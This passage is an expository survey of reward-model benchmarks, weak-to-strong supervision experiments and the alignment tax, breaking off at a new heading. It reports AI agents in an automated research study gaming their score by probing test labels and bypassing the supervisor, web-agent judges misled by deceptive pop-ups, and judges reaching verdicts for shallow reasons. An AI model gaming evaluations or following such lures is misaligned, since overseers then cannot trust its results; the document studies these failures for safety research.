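*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six subsets. In five, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth, Ties, contains questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and has its own scoring rule. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished questions from real chatbot users.

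For the mathematics subset, several models strong at mathematics answered each question five times, and their most common answer became the provisional key. A language model graded the answers against this key. The researchers then chose one right and three wrong answers for each of 183 questions and checked every one by hand, because automatic graders make mistakes with rounding, units and long answers.

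The 450 safety prompts come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline at least in part. GPT-4o judged the answers against written rules for each kind of request, and the researchers again checked every example. They left out categories where people disagree about what a model should do. Each prompt has one refusal and three answers that comply. In a published example, a user asks for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun. The right answer refuses because of the risk of infection and scarring, and the wrong answers list the parts.

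Most recent models refused these requests correctly, so the researchers had trouble finding wrong answers. They got them from weaker models, from one model with deliberately little safety training, and from prompts that trick a model into complying. The wrong answers in mathematics came from capable models making mistakes. A reward model therefore has to find an error in a competent-looking solution in the mathematics subset, and tell a refusal from a set of instructions in the safety subset.

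Two more subsets relate to safety in a broader sense. Factuality tests whether a reward model can detect false statements, which matters for honesty. Two language models judged which answers were accurate, and about 30% of the candidates were removed because the models disagreed. Precise Instruction Following adds a constraint to an ordinary question, such as answering without the letter "u", and a small program checks whether each answer obeys it. All four answers to a prompt come from the same model, so differences in general quality reveal little about which answers obey the constraint. The remaining subset, Focus, tests whether a reward model can distinguish answers that address the question from answers that drift to a related one.

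### High scores for safety, lower ones for facts

The table shows results for six of the strongest judges that Malik and colleagues tested. Scores are corrected for chance, so random guessing would score zero on average. The first three judges are reward models that output a number, and the other three are language models that compare or rate answers in words.

| Judge | Safety | Facts | Mathematics | Precise instructions | Focus |
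|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 79 | 70 | 55 | 98 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95 | 65 | 60 | 23 | 87 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 96 | 69 | 56 | 17 | 89 |
| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 88 | 83 | 64 | 39 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 | 67 | 86 | 49 | 74 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 77 | 67 | 23 | 82 |

On these figures, reward models do better on safety than on mathematics, although safety was predicted to lag. Of the 21 top judges that Malik and colleagues list, only Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate on mathematics than on safety. This exception may be partly because providers of commercial models filter some harmful requests before the model can judge them, which would lower its safety score.

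The pattern changes if "safety" includes honesty and staying within instructions. All 21 judges were less accurate on facts than on refusals, and the Skywork model based on Gemma did little better than guessing on precise instructions. Scores on Focus, a capability task, are as high as those on safety. In both subsets, the wrong answers are visibly different in kind from the right one, whereas in the other three they are attempts at the same thing that fail in some detail. That difference explains the ranking of the columns at least as well as the distinction between safety and capability does.

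It also fits Christiano's argument about goals that are hard to judge. Precise instructions fit the argument less well, because a program can check them perfectly. But a reward model trained on people's preferences has no such program, and must learn to count letters and words from examples of what people liked.

Training data also affect how reward models score on safety and facts. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same starting models on two sets of comparisons: about 270,000 judgements made by GPT-4o, and Skywork's curated set of about 80,000. With the smaller set, safety accuracy was 5 to 9 points higher for each of five starting models, and accuracy on facts was 8 to 13 points lower. A developer can therefore shift the gap between safety and facts by about 15 to 20 points by changing only the data.

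### Mathematics catches up on RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models respond to the content of an answer or to its appearance. It includes each right and wrong answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and lists. Pairing each right version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt. A comparison is easy if the right answer is more elaborate, normal if the styles match, and hard if the wrong answer is more elaborate. Random guessing scores 50% at every level.

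For chat, the researchers used a trick prompt to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers, and people checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until they had one answer that passed an automatic check and one that failed. The safety part has harmful prompts that a model should refuse, such as how to make a bomb. It also has harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where a model should help rather than refuse.

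The best model tested, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 95.7% on safety, 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on mathematics and 54.5% on code. On hard comparisons, its scores fell to 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code, so it usually preferred a better-presented wrong answer to the right one.

Later judges have closed most of this gap in mathematics. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collects scores for generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. The next table gives the averages, corrected for chance. The top two rows are older reward models that only output scores, and the bottom three are generative.

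| Reward model | Safety | Chat | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 91 | 39 | 21 | 9 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 75 | 42 | 20 | 19 |
| RM-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 91 | 48 | 84 | 48 |
| GRAM-R² | 92 | 52 | 80 | 61 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 87 | 50 | 91 | 69 |

Safety scores barely moved because they were already close to the maximum, while mathematics scores rose from poor to excellent. A judge that works through a problem can compare its own solution with the two it is given, which a model that assigns a score in one step can hardly do. Skill at solving problems is not enough to make a model a good judge. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model without special training as a judge, scored 74.3% on mathematics and only 51.0% on code. Some of the improvement may also come from newer models having seen the mathematics problems in training,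 since RM-Bench takes them from a public collection.

The large advantage for safety in 2024 was therefore mostly due to judges' poor performance on mathematics and code. Judges have improved least on chat, where they have to notice false statements about the world, and they now do much worse on it than on mathematics.

### Sound judgement or the look of a refusal

In RewardBench 2's safety subset, the correct answer is always the refusal. A program that searched for phrases such as "I can't assist with that" could score very well without distinguishing dangerous requests from safe ones, so a high score is poor evidence that a reward model can make this distinction. *RewardBench* had already reported that reward models struggled to balance refusing too much against refusing too little.

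RM-Bench can reveal a bias towards refusing, because a reward model that always preferred refusals would get nearly all the harmless prompts wrong. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) measured a reward model separately on the two kinds of safety prompt. They trained it from the language model Gemma 2 9B on about 74,500 comparisons and repeated the training with five random seeds. They then tried to remove its bias towards long answers. They estimated how much each training pair affected the model's errors on easy and hard comparisons, gave more weight to pairs that would reduce the bias and less to pairs that would increase it, and retrained the model. About 5% of pairs received a negative weight, and for these they swapped the winning and losing answers.

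The table shows the percentage of correct choices before and after this treatment.

| Task | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 99.1 → 92.8 | 98.6 → 99.4 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| Answering harmless requests | 96.3 → 52.2 | 92.2 → 75.4 | 74.9 → 89.1 |
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
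| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |

Before the treatment, the model did well on both kinds of safety prompt when the answers matched in style, so it had learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, not just a general preference for refusals. It also kept choosing the correct refusal when the harmful answer was longer and better formatted, although the same change of style severely reduced its performance in chat and mathematics.

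The model's preference for helpful answers to harmless requests held up less well. After the length correction, it chose the helpful answer only slightly more than half the time when that answer was more elaborate than the refusal. Even when the two answers matched in style, its score fell by 17 points. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs, less than 3% of the data, in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. They confirmed this by changing how they treated those pairs. The model had learned from these pairs both that needless refusals are bad and that longer answers are good, so correcting for length also weakened the lesson about refusals.

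GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong answers for the other tasks, but it would not write dangerous answers to the harmful prompts, so an uncensored version of Llama wrote them. A reward model may therefore distinguish the answers by which model wrote them as well as by their content. Liu and colleagues also found that the correctness scores from Nemotron-340B-Reward, which scores correctness and wordiness separately, clearly separated right from wrong answers only for safety. They attributed this to how different the two safety answers were. These reward models reliably recognise a plain refusal of a plainly harmful request, but the tests contain few borderline requests, partial refusals or examples of disguised harm, which require finer judgement.

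### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models make it possible to look for shortcuts in what they write. Wang, Liu and colleagues started from comparisons in which human experts had explained their choices. They had GPT-5 break each explanation into separate concrete points, keeping examples with three to seven points. Judges then had to list their own reasons, and another language model matched the two lists, allowing each reason to count for at most one human point. The resulting measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of human points that the judge found:

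$$\text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{|R_k|}$$

where $S_k$ is the total matching score on example $k$ and $|R_k|$ is the number of points the human made.

One example asks for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The experts preferred the second of two answers because the first left out the name, used hashtags and broke the length limit, though they noted that the second left out a required idea. The OpenAI models o3 and o3-mini also chose the second answer. The stronger o3 identified three of the experts' four points, while the smaller o3-mini identified none and instead praised the emoji and clear labels.

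The best of 19 language models reached a consistency of only about 0.4. This shortfall overstates how often the models judged for bad reasons, because a judge limited to a fixed number of reasons, such as five, cannot match all seven of an expert's, and even two careful people would write different lists. The comparison between training methods is firmer evidence. When the researchers rewarded a judge only for agreeing with the human verdict, its consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Multiplying the verdict score by a score for the reasons raised consistency to 0.37.

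The paper uses "deceptive alignment" for correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons, but the term usually means a system hiding its goals from its trainers. The experiments show only that a judge stops doing laborious checking when easier cues earn the same reward.

None of the human explanations concerned safety, so the study does not directly show whether reward models prefer refusals for good reasons. Its RM-Bench results give some indirect evidence. For the larger of two judges, rewarding reasons as well as verdicts raised accuracy from 68.7% to 74.9% on chat and from 81.3% to 84.4% on code, but accuracy on safety stayed at 93.6%. The safety verdicts may have needed little reasoning, or the extra training may not have helped because it contained no reasons about safety.

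### Judging the steps of an agent

An agent that clicks through websites or controls a household robot can do harm without writing anything harmful. *Agent-RewardBench* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can judge such an agent's individual steps. Its 1,136 pairs of right and wrong steps cover perception, planning and safety. The models tested were general models that take images and text and had no special training as reward models for agents.

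Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Guessing scores 50%, as does always choosing the first answer.

| Judge | Perception | Planning | Safety on the web | Safety in the home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 73.2 | 17.5 | 61.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 54.5 | 58.8 | 35.0 | 56.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.3 | 71.2 | 15.0 | 29.9 |
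| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73.4 | 69.6 | 23.5 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 66.1 | 64.7 | 26.0 | 69.5 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 52.8 | 47.8 | 49.0 | 54.9 |

GPT-4o scored 61.4% overall and 39.2% on safety, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 57.9% and 22.4%. The overall scores average seven scenarios, only two of which concern safety, so they understate how poorly the models did on safety. Weighting perception, planning and safety equally would lower GPT-4o's overall score to 59.4%.

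GPT-4o scored 17.5% on web safety, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two steps. Reversing every verdict would have raised the score to 82.5%, so GPT-4o could distinguish the two steps but usually chose the wrong one.

The web tests use pop-ups designed to lure an agent into an unsafe action. In one, the agent has to find a control on a page, and a pop-up displays the same words as the control. One answer points to the page's menu and the other, unsafe one points to the middle of the pop-up. The judge sees the same screenshot as the agent, so the pop-up can mislead both. Stronger models did worse on web safety, and in all three families tested with a larger and a smaller model, the larger one did worse. This might be because a model that can barely read the screen, like Phi-3.5-vision, picks at random, while one that reads it well matches the unsafe answer to the words in the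 pop-up.

Men and colleagues blame a lack of targeted training, which is compatible with this explanation, but they did not test this by training a judge on such attacks. Their choice of pairs also lowered the scores, because they had three small models attempt the candidates and kept those of medium or high difficulty. They did this for perception and planning too, so it cannot fully explain the gap.

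In the household tasks, a robot has to add a warning when its task is dangerous, such as putting a fork in a microwave. GPT-4o did better than chance and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much worse. There are only 82 household pairs and the results show no clear pattern by model size, so they do not support a general rule that more capable judges are less safe.

GPT-4o scored 91.7% on RM-Bench's safety questions, but recognising harmful requests in a chat did not prepare it to recognise a manipulated step on a website. The agent tasks come close to measuring judgement without reward modelling, because nobody had trained these judges for the work. The models all date from 2024, so their scores don't show how well a current model would do, with or without such training.

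### Does an accurate judge produce a better system?

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives

$$y_{\text{best}} = \arg\max_{1 \le j \le n} r(x, y_j)$$

The language model itself does not change. If ties are rare, selection shifts the distribution of answers by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of

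$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is 1.84 for 16 answers and 5.91 for 1,000.

Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each question in seven tests. A reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the answers it chose. The tests covered mathematics, reasoning, facts, code, instruction following and general chat. None measured refusals or other safe behaviour, so the correlation supports using the benchmark to predict capability but doesn't show whether its safety subset predicts safe behaviour.

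Agent-RewardBench has a similar limit. Men and colleagues used five of their judges to guide an agent's search through 100 web tasks and found a correlation of 0.98 between the judges' benchmark scores and the agent's success. They measured the agent's success at ordinary tasks but did not measure its resistance to attacks.

Accuracy was a much weaker predictor when Malik and colleagues used reward models for reinforcement learning. They used PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against each of 17 reward models. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training.

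| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a related Tulu model, both data sets | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Built on Tulu, trained for three passes at a high learning rate | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on Tulu, with training labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The last two columns average different tests, so only comparisons within a column are valid. A very poor reward model seriously damaged the trained system, but among decent ones built on the Tulu family, a 19-point difference in accuracy had no effect on it. The most accurate of the four was the best at picking answers out of 16 but was almost useless for PPO. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model works well in reinforcement learning if it is built from the same model as the system being trained and was trained on similar prompts.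 A developer who picks the top reward model on a leaderboard may therefore get a worse result than one who trains a mediocre one in-house.

Liu and colleagues did include safety when they compared RM-Bench with trained systems. Using four reward models and the systems trained on them, they found a correlation of 0.55 across mathematics, code and safety (p = 0.07), which is suggestive at best. The two measurements are also not independent, because one of the two safety tests for the trained systems was XSTest, which supplies many of RM-Bench's safety prompts.

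An earlier experiment helps to explain why accuracy on a fixed set of answers can mislead. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed a way to measure true quality cheaply, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the starting model, simple curves described the gain in gold score:

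$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. For best-of-n sampling, true quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models allowed larger gains before the decline.

A benchmark tests a reward model on preselected answers, but optimisation favours answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers contain a harmful flaw and that the reward model ranks these answers above all others. The flaw would hardly affect accuracy on a random sample of answers, but best-of-16 sampling would return a flawed answer about 15% of the time ($1 - 0.99^{16} \approx 0.15$), and best-of-1,000 would do so almost always. The same arithmetic applies to flaws in mathematical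 proofs, but a check against the known answer can catch those, whereas for safety a reward model with 97% accuracy may be the only check.

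## Weak-to-strong training on three kinds of task

The reward models in these benchmarks learned from judges who could usually tell a good answer from a bad one. As AI systems take on work that people cannot follow, judges will make more mistakes, and reward models may learn those mistakes. In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this problem, with small language models standing in for people and larger ones for the more capable systems that people would have to supervise. The team applied the same training method to language questions, chess puzzles and reward modelling, so the experiment also compares how one technique performs on different types of task.

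### A small model as the supervisor

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had gone through pretraining, the initial training on text, but no RLHF. Pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. For each task, Burns and colleagues trained a small supervisor on correct answers from half of the data and had it label the other half for a larger model, the student. They scored each student by its performance gap recovered.

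A student trained on poor labels can copy its supervisor, including the mistakes, or it can use the labels to infer the task and answer from its own knowledge. Burns and colleagues hoped for the second. A model that can write complicated code probably has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, so a supervisor may only need to draw this knowledge out.

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets, which the researchers turned into yes-or-no questions on which guessing scores 50%. Their subjects included science, common sense, the sentiment of tweets and moral judgement. In chess, the model read the moves leading up to a position and had to produce the best next move. For reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, using comparisons that OpenAI had collected to train ChatGPT. The researchers did not use the resulting reward models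 to train a chatbot.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | With a larger student | Fix that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | From over 20% to over 50% | Rises | Confidence term |
| Chess puzzles | From near zero to over 40% | Falls | Intermediate models |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Roughly constant | Extra unsupervised training |

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but by very different amounts. On language questions, students recovered more of the gap when they or their supervisors were larger. In chess, the smallest supervisors were almost useless, and some large students trained by them solved fewer puzzles than they had before training on puzzles. All the models' pretraining data included chess games. In reward modelling, students did badly even when they were only slightly larger than their supervisors.

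Weak supervision worked much less well on chess, a capability task with exact answers, than on language questions. The three results therefore do not correspond to whether a task tests safety or capability, or to how easily a person could check the answers.

### Each fix suited one kind of task

Plain training rewards the student for agreeing with its supervisor even when the supervisor is wrong. To counter this on the language questions, Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers. The quantity to minimise becomes

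$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f, f_w) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f, \hat f)$$

where CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between two predictions. Here $f$ is the student's probability for "yes", $f_w$ is the supervisor's, and $\hat f$ is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. The weight $\alpha$ rises to 0.75 for the largest students. Suppose the supervisor puts the probability at 30%, while the student puts it at 80%, which rounds to 1. The student's target is then $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so training makes it slightly surer of itself, whereas plain training would pull it down towards 30%.

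This raised the median gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it slightly hurt smaller students. Setting the rounding threshold also requires knowing the mix of right answers, here half "yes" and half "no", which is practical only when a question has few possible answers.

As a safety measure, the confidence term has a drawback: it gives the student's own predictions up to three times the weight of the supervisor's labels. This is safe only if the student's predictions are better and the student has no reason to mislead. Burns and colleagues state a version of this assumption, supposing that pretrained models will be intelligent but have no long-term goals of their own.

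In chess, weak supervision had worked best when the supervisor was only slightly smaller than the student, so the researchers put two intermediate models between the smallest and the largest. Each model learned from the next smaller one and then labelled new puzzles for the next larger one. Large students improved most. The same procedure brought only small gains on language questions and none in reward modelling, where small differences in size had not helped much.

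For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, including every candidate answer, good or bad, before showing it any preference labels. This raised the gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though they gave the fully supervised model the same extra training. However, people or stronger models wrote some of the answers, so the text may have given the student help that nobody could provide for a system more capable than any person.

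### Why reward modelling came last

Burns and colleagues listed the difference between the language tasks and reward modelling as an open question. They did examine two possible causes of poor results in general. The student may learn its supervisor's errors, and the task may not be salient to the student, meaning the relevant concept is not already prominent in its internal workings.

Reward models showed clear signs of having learned their supervisors' errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before it had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap. On language questions, it would have recovered about 15 points more, so learning the supervisor's errors cannot easily explain why reward modelling did worse.

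Salience fits the results better. Many of the language questions resemble things people write online, while few texts record which of two chatbot answers a contractor would choose. Reading the conversations first also helped the student, which suggests that the task had not been salient to it before. Combined with stopping training at the best moment, this step raised the share of the gap recovered to about 30–40%, close to the results of plain training on the other tasks. But finding the best moment requires the correct answers, so the combination can help diagnose the problem but can't be used in practice.

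Noise in human preferences is another possible explanation, but it probably matters less than it seems. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the test labels is wrong at random, a true accuracy of $a$ is measured as $\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)a$. This shrinks the differences in accuracy between the supervisor, the student and the fully supervised model by the same factor, so the share of the gap recovered does not change.

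The poor result for RLHF concerns the reward model, which is trained to represent what people want. Developers can keep improving a model's mathematics with verifiable rewards after it has overtaken its human teachers, but a reward model still depends on what those teachers can judge. If the reward model recovers only a tenth of the gain that better supervision would have achieved, the system's skill may grow much faster than its ability to tell what people want. Burns and colleagues concluded that simple RLHF would probably scale poorly to systems more capable than people.

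The experiment is still not a direct comparison of safety with capability, because the ChatGPT comparisons cover chatbot answers in general, and four of the 22 language tasks are about moral judgement, which is arguably at least as relevant to safety. Burns and colleagues replaced the names of the language datasets with numbers in their detailed results for confidentiality, so readers cannot tell whether results were worse on the moral judgement tasks than on those about science or sentiment.

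### Would human mistakes be easier to copy?

A small language model makes different mistakes from a person. Large students in the experiment had trouble copying their supervisors' errors, and the larger the student, the fewer errors it copied. Future systems will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because they train on so much human writing. If so, they could learn to give the answer a person would give, even when that person is wrong.

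Burns and colleagues raised this objection and tested how much it matters. In one experiment, they built a supervisor from a subset of the student's own internal features, so that the student could reproduce its answers perfectly. The student barely improved on the supervisor. They then took correct labels and flipped some at random until the labels were only as accurate as that supervisor. The student trained on these labels was far more accurate than the labels themselves, because random errors contain no pattern to learn.

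They also made the supervisor trivial to copy by adding its answer to the text of every question. The average share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, or from about 80% to about 5% with the confidence term. These are extreme cases, but they show that the student's performance does not depend only on the supervisor's accuracy.

A later theoretical paper, *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), explains why. A supervisor's errors harm the student to the extent that they overlap with patterns the student can represent. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) gives a small example in which two supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but one's student ends up with an error of 3 and the other's with 6. The student does better when its supervisor's largest error lies in a direction the student cannot represent and so cannot learn.

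A model that has read much of what people have written can presumably represent most human errors, which makes it more likely to copy the errors of human supervisors. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their results may be too optimistic for this reason. They suggested testing whether the findings hold when young schoolchildren supervise the strongest current models, but did not run the test.

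Another way to avoid human mistakes is to train only on cases that people find easy. Ngo's view that good behaviour would carry over from easily judged tasks to harder ones depends on something like this working. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles, those rated below a cutoff that they varied from 800 to 1,300. The models often improved on puzzles rated up to about 1,500. On puzzles rated above 2,000, the training did not help and sometimes made the models slightly worse. Large models trained on easy language questions often did well on the full range. Neither result tests Ngo's claim, which was that a model would keep trying to do what people intend, but the chess result shows that training on easy cases does not guarantee better performance on hard ones.

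### Had the students seen the tasks before?

The other main objection is that the student's pretraining data may have contained the answers. Simple science questions like those in the tests almost certainly appear in GPT-4's training text, at least in some form. Knowledge that no person has ever had, such as whether a new kind of computer program is safe, may not appear in any text, so it could be much harder to draw out of a future system.

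Burns and colleagues tested weak supervision on images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were DINO models, which learn from pictures without category labels. AlexNet labelled 56.6% of test images correctly. The smaller student scored 60.7% after learning from AlexNet's labels and 63.7% after learning from correct ones, so it recovered 58% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and its own accuracy with correct labels. The larger student scored 64.2% and 74.9%, so it recovered a smaller share, 42%, despite being more capable. These results show that weak supervision can draw out knowledge that a student acquired without seeing the task, but the experiment did not test any skill that people lack.

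Later papers examine where a student's improvement comes from. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which the student learns the easy features of a task from its teacher and supplies the hard ones from its broader pretraining. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) describes tests of 12 pairs of openly available models on 15 of the original language tasks. The researchers looked at questions that the supervisor got wrong but the strong model got right after training on correct answers. If a student trained by the supervisor also gets these right, it must be using its own knowledge. On test questions, the students' answers resembled those of the strong model trained on correct answers more than those of the supervisor, although the students also picked up some knowledge that only the supervisor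 had.

Both results support the hope that weak labels can draw out what a model knows. They also imply that the outcome depends more on pretraining, so the objection is stronger for safety questions that pretraining does not prepare a model to answer.

### AI agents search for better methods

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used nine AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 to search for better weak-to-strong training methods, as described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments, shared their findings and received a score for each attempt. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and the student was a Qwen model with four billion, both far smaller than the best models of the time.

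The three tasks were again predicting which of two chat answers people prefer, judging whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct, and judging whether a program is correct. The agents developed their methods on chat preferences. The chat test included both prompts like those in the training data and prompts from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, which neither model had trained on.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap on chat preferences. The agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The researchers then applied the best method to the other tasks, adjusting its numerical settings but not its design. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, this method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in code. The second-best method recovered 75%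 in mathematics but worsened performance on code, because it relied on the student's untrained judgement, which was poor for code.

In this study, scores were higher on the preference task than on the two capability tasks, the reverse of what one would expect from the OpenAI experiment. But the agents had spent 800 hours improving their score on chat preferences and none on mathematics or code, so the order is weak evidence of which task is harder. The earlier methods recovered only around 20% on most of the tasks. A low score for reward modelling can therefore reflect how little effort has gone into the method.

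The 97% is probably too high. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set in effect became part of the development process. Some agents tried many random starting points and kept whichever scored best. Others changed one answer at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. On mathematics, one agent ignored the supervisor and picked the most common answer to each problem, and on code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic says the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. The results on mathematics and code are better evidence for the winning method, because the agents had not developed it on those tasks.

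The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's training systems and data about which chat answers people found helpful. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which could have been due to chance. The summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as EM Posterior, which had recovered 78% of the gap in the original test.

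EM Posterior first prompts the untrained strong model to choose the better of two answers, using several wordings and both orders. It uses the strength and consistency of these choices to estimate which of the supervisor's labels are likely to be wrong, corrects them, trains the strong model on the corrected labels, and repeats the process with the improved model. On Anthropic's data, the untrained model had only slight preferences between answers, which gave the method little basis for correcting the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they worded the question badly, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B and did not let the model reason first. The trial tested helpfulness, so it provides no evidence about safety training.

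Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, distinguish failures that benchmarks can already measure, such as deception, from problems that are hard to supervise, such as overseeing systems more capable than people. Weak-to-strong training is a model of the second kind of problem, but the agents could make progress on it because the researchers had the right answers and could score every attempt. Nobody could do that for a task beyond human judgement.

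### Reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness

Later studies have used preferences that are explicitly about safety. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports tests of small GPT-2 and Pythia models on a dataset of harmless and harmful answers, with 4,000 examples for each stage. The supervisor's errors limited what the student could learn, and overfitting to the weak labels also hurt its performance. The tests included no capability task, so they cannot show whether harmlessness is harder to teach than a capability.

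*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* allows a more direct comparison because it applies the same methods to three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The supervisors had between one and two billion parameters, and the students had eight billion. The researchers trained each student on one dataset and tested it on the others in the same category. They scored transfer as how much the student outperformed its supervisor on the new data, minus any loss in performance on the dataset it was trained on.

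Gains did not transfer reliably to new datasets in either category. A Qwen student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness data beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on that data but by only 0.52 on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. Another student was trained on the helpfulness dataset HelpSteer3 with ANCHOR, a method that keeps the student's internal representations close to their state before training. It gained 4.69 points on one new dataset and lost 2.61 on the other. ANCHOR gave the best or joint best result in 41 of 60 comparisons. In SEAM, the strong model writes out reasons and the weak one picks the label. In one test, SEAM led by 9.95 and 6.25 points on new helpfulness data but fell 15.67 points behind its supervisor on the data it had trained on.

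The researchers also tried the confidence term that had worked so well on language questions. On one harmlessness dataset, it recovered 1,537.5% of the gap. A gain of 1.23 points over a gap of only 0.08 would produce that figure. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, the same student had a transfer score of −0.39.

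## What safety training costs in general ability

A technique that works well on safety tasks may go unused if it makes a model worse at other tasks. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax and measure it by testing the model with and without safety training. Their results range from a loss of about 30 percentage points on reasoning tests to a gain of several points.

### What InstructGPT lost and gained

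After OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT in 2022, the model did worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene (HellaSwag), and translating French into English. The training rewarded good answers to customers' requests, nearly half of which asked for open-ended writing, and did little to preserve the model's other skills.

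The researchers' remedy was to continue some of the original training alongside RLHF. They added a third term to the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the text on which GPT-3 originally trained and $z$ is a passage from it. The new term rewards the model for predicting ordinary text well, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. Adding it reduced the drops in score on all the tests. The model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lower on SQuAD, DROP and translation. The researchers also tried raising $\beta$, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, but this lost much of the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

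Safety improved unevenly. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, and it wrote about 25% fewer toxic answers when the prompt asked it to be respectful. It was not significantly better on tests of bias. The contractors also preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A customer would therefore have found InstructGPT much better than GPT-3 for help with writing but worse for translation.

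### Reasoning models and short refusals

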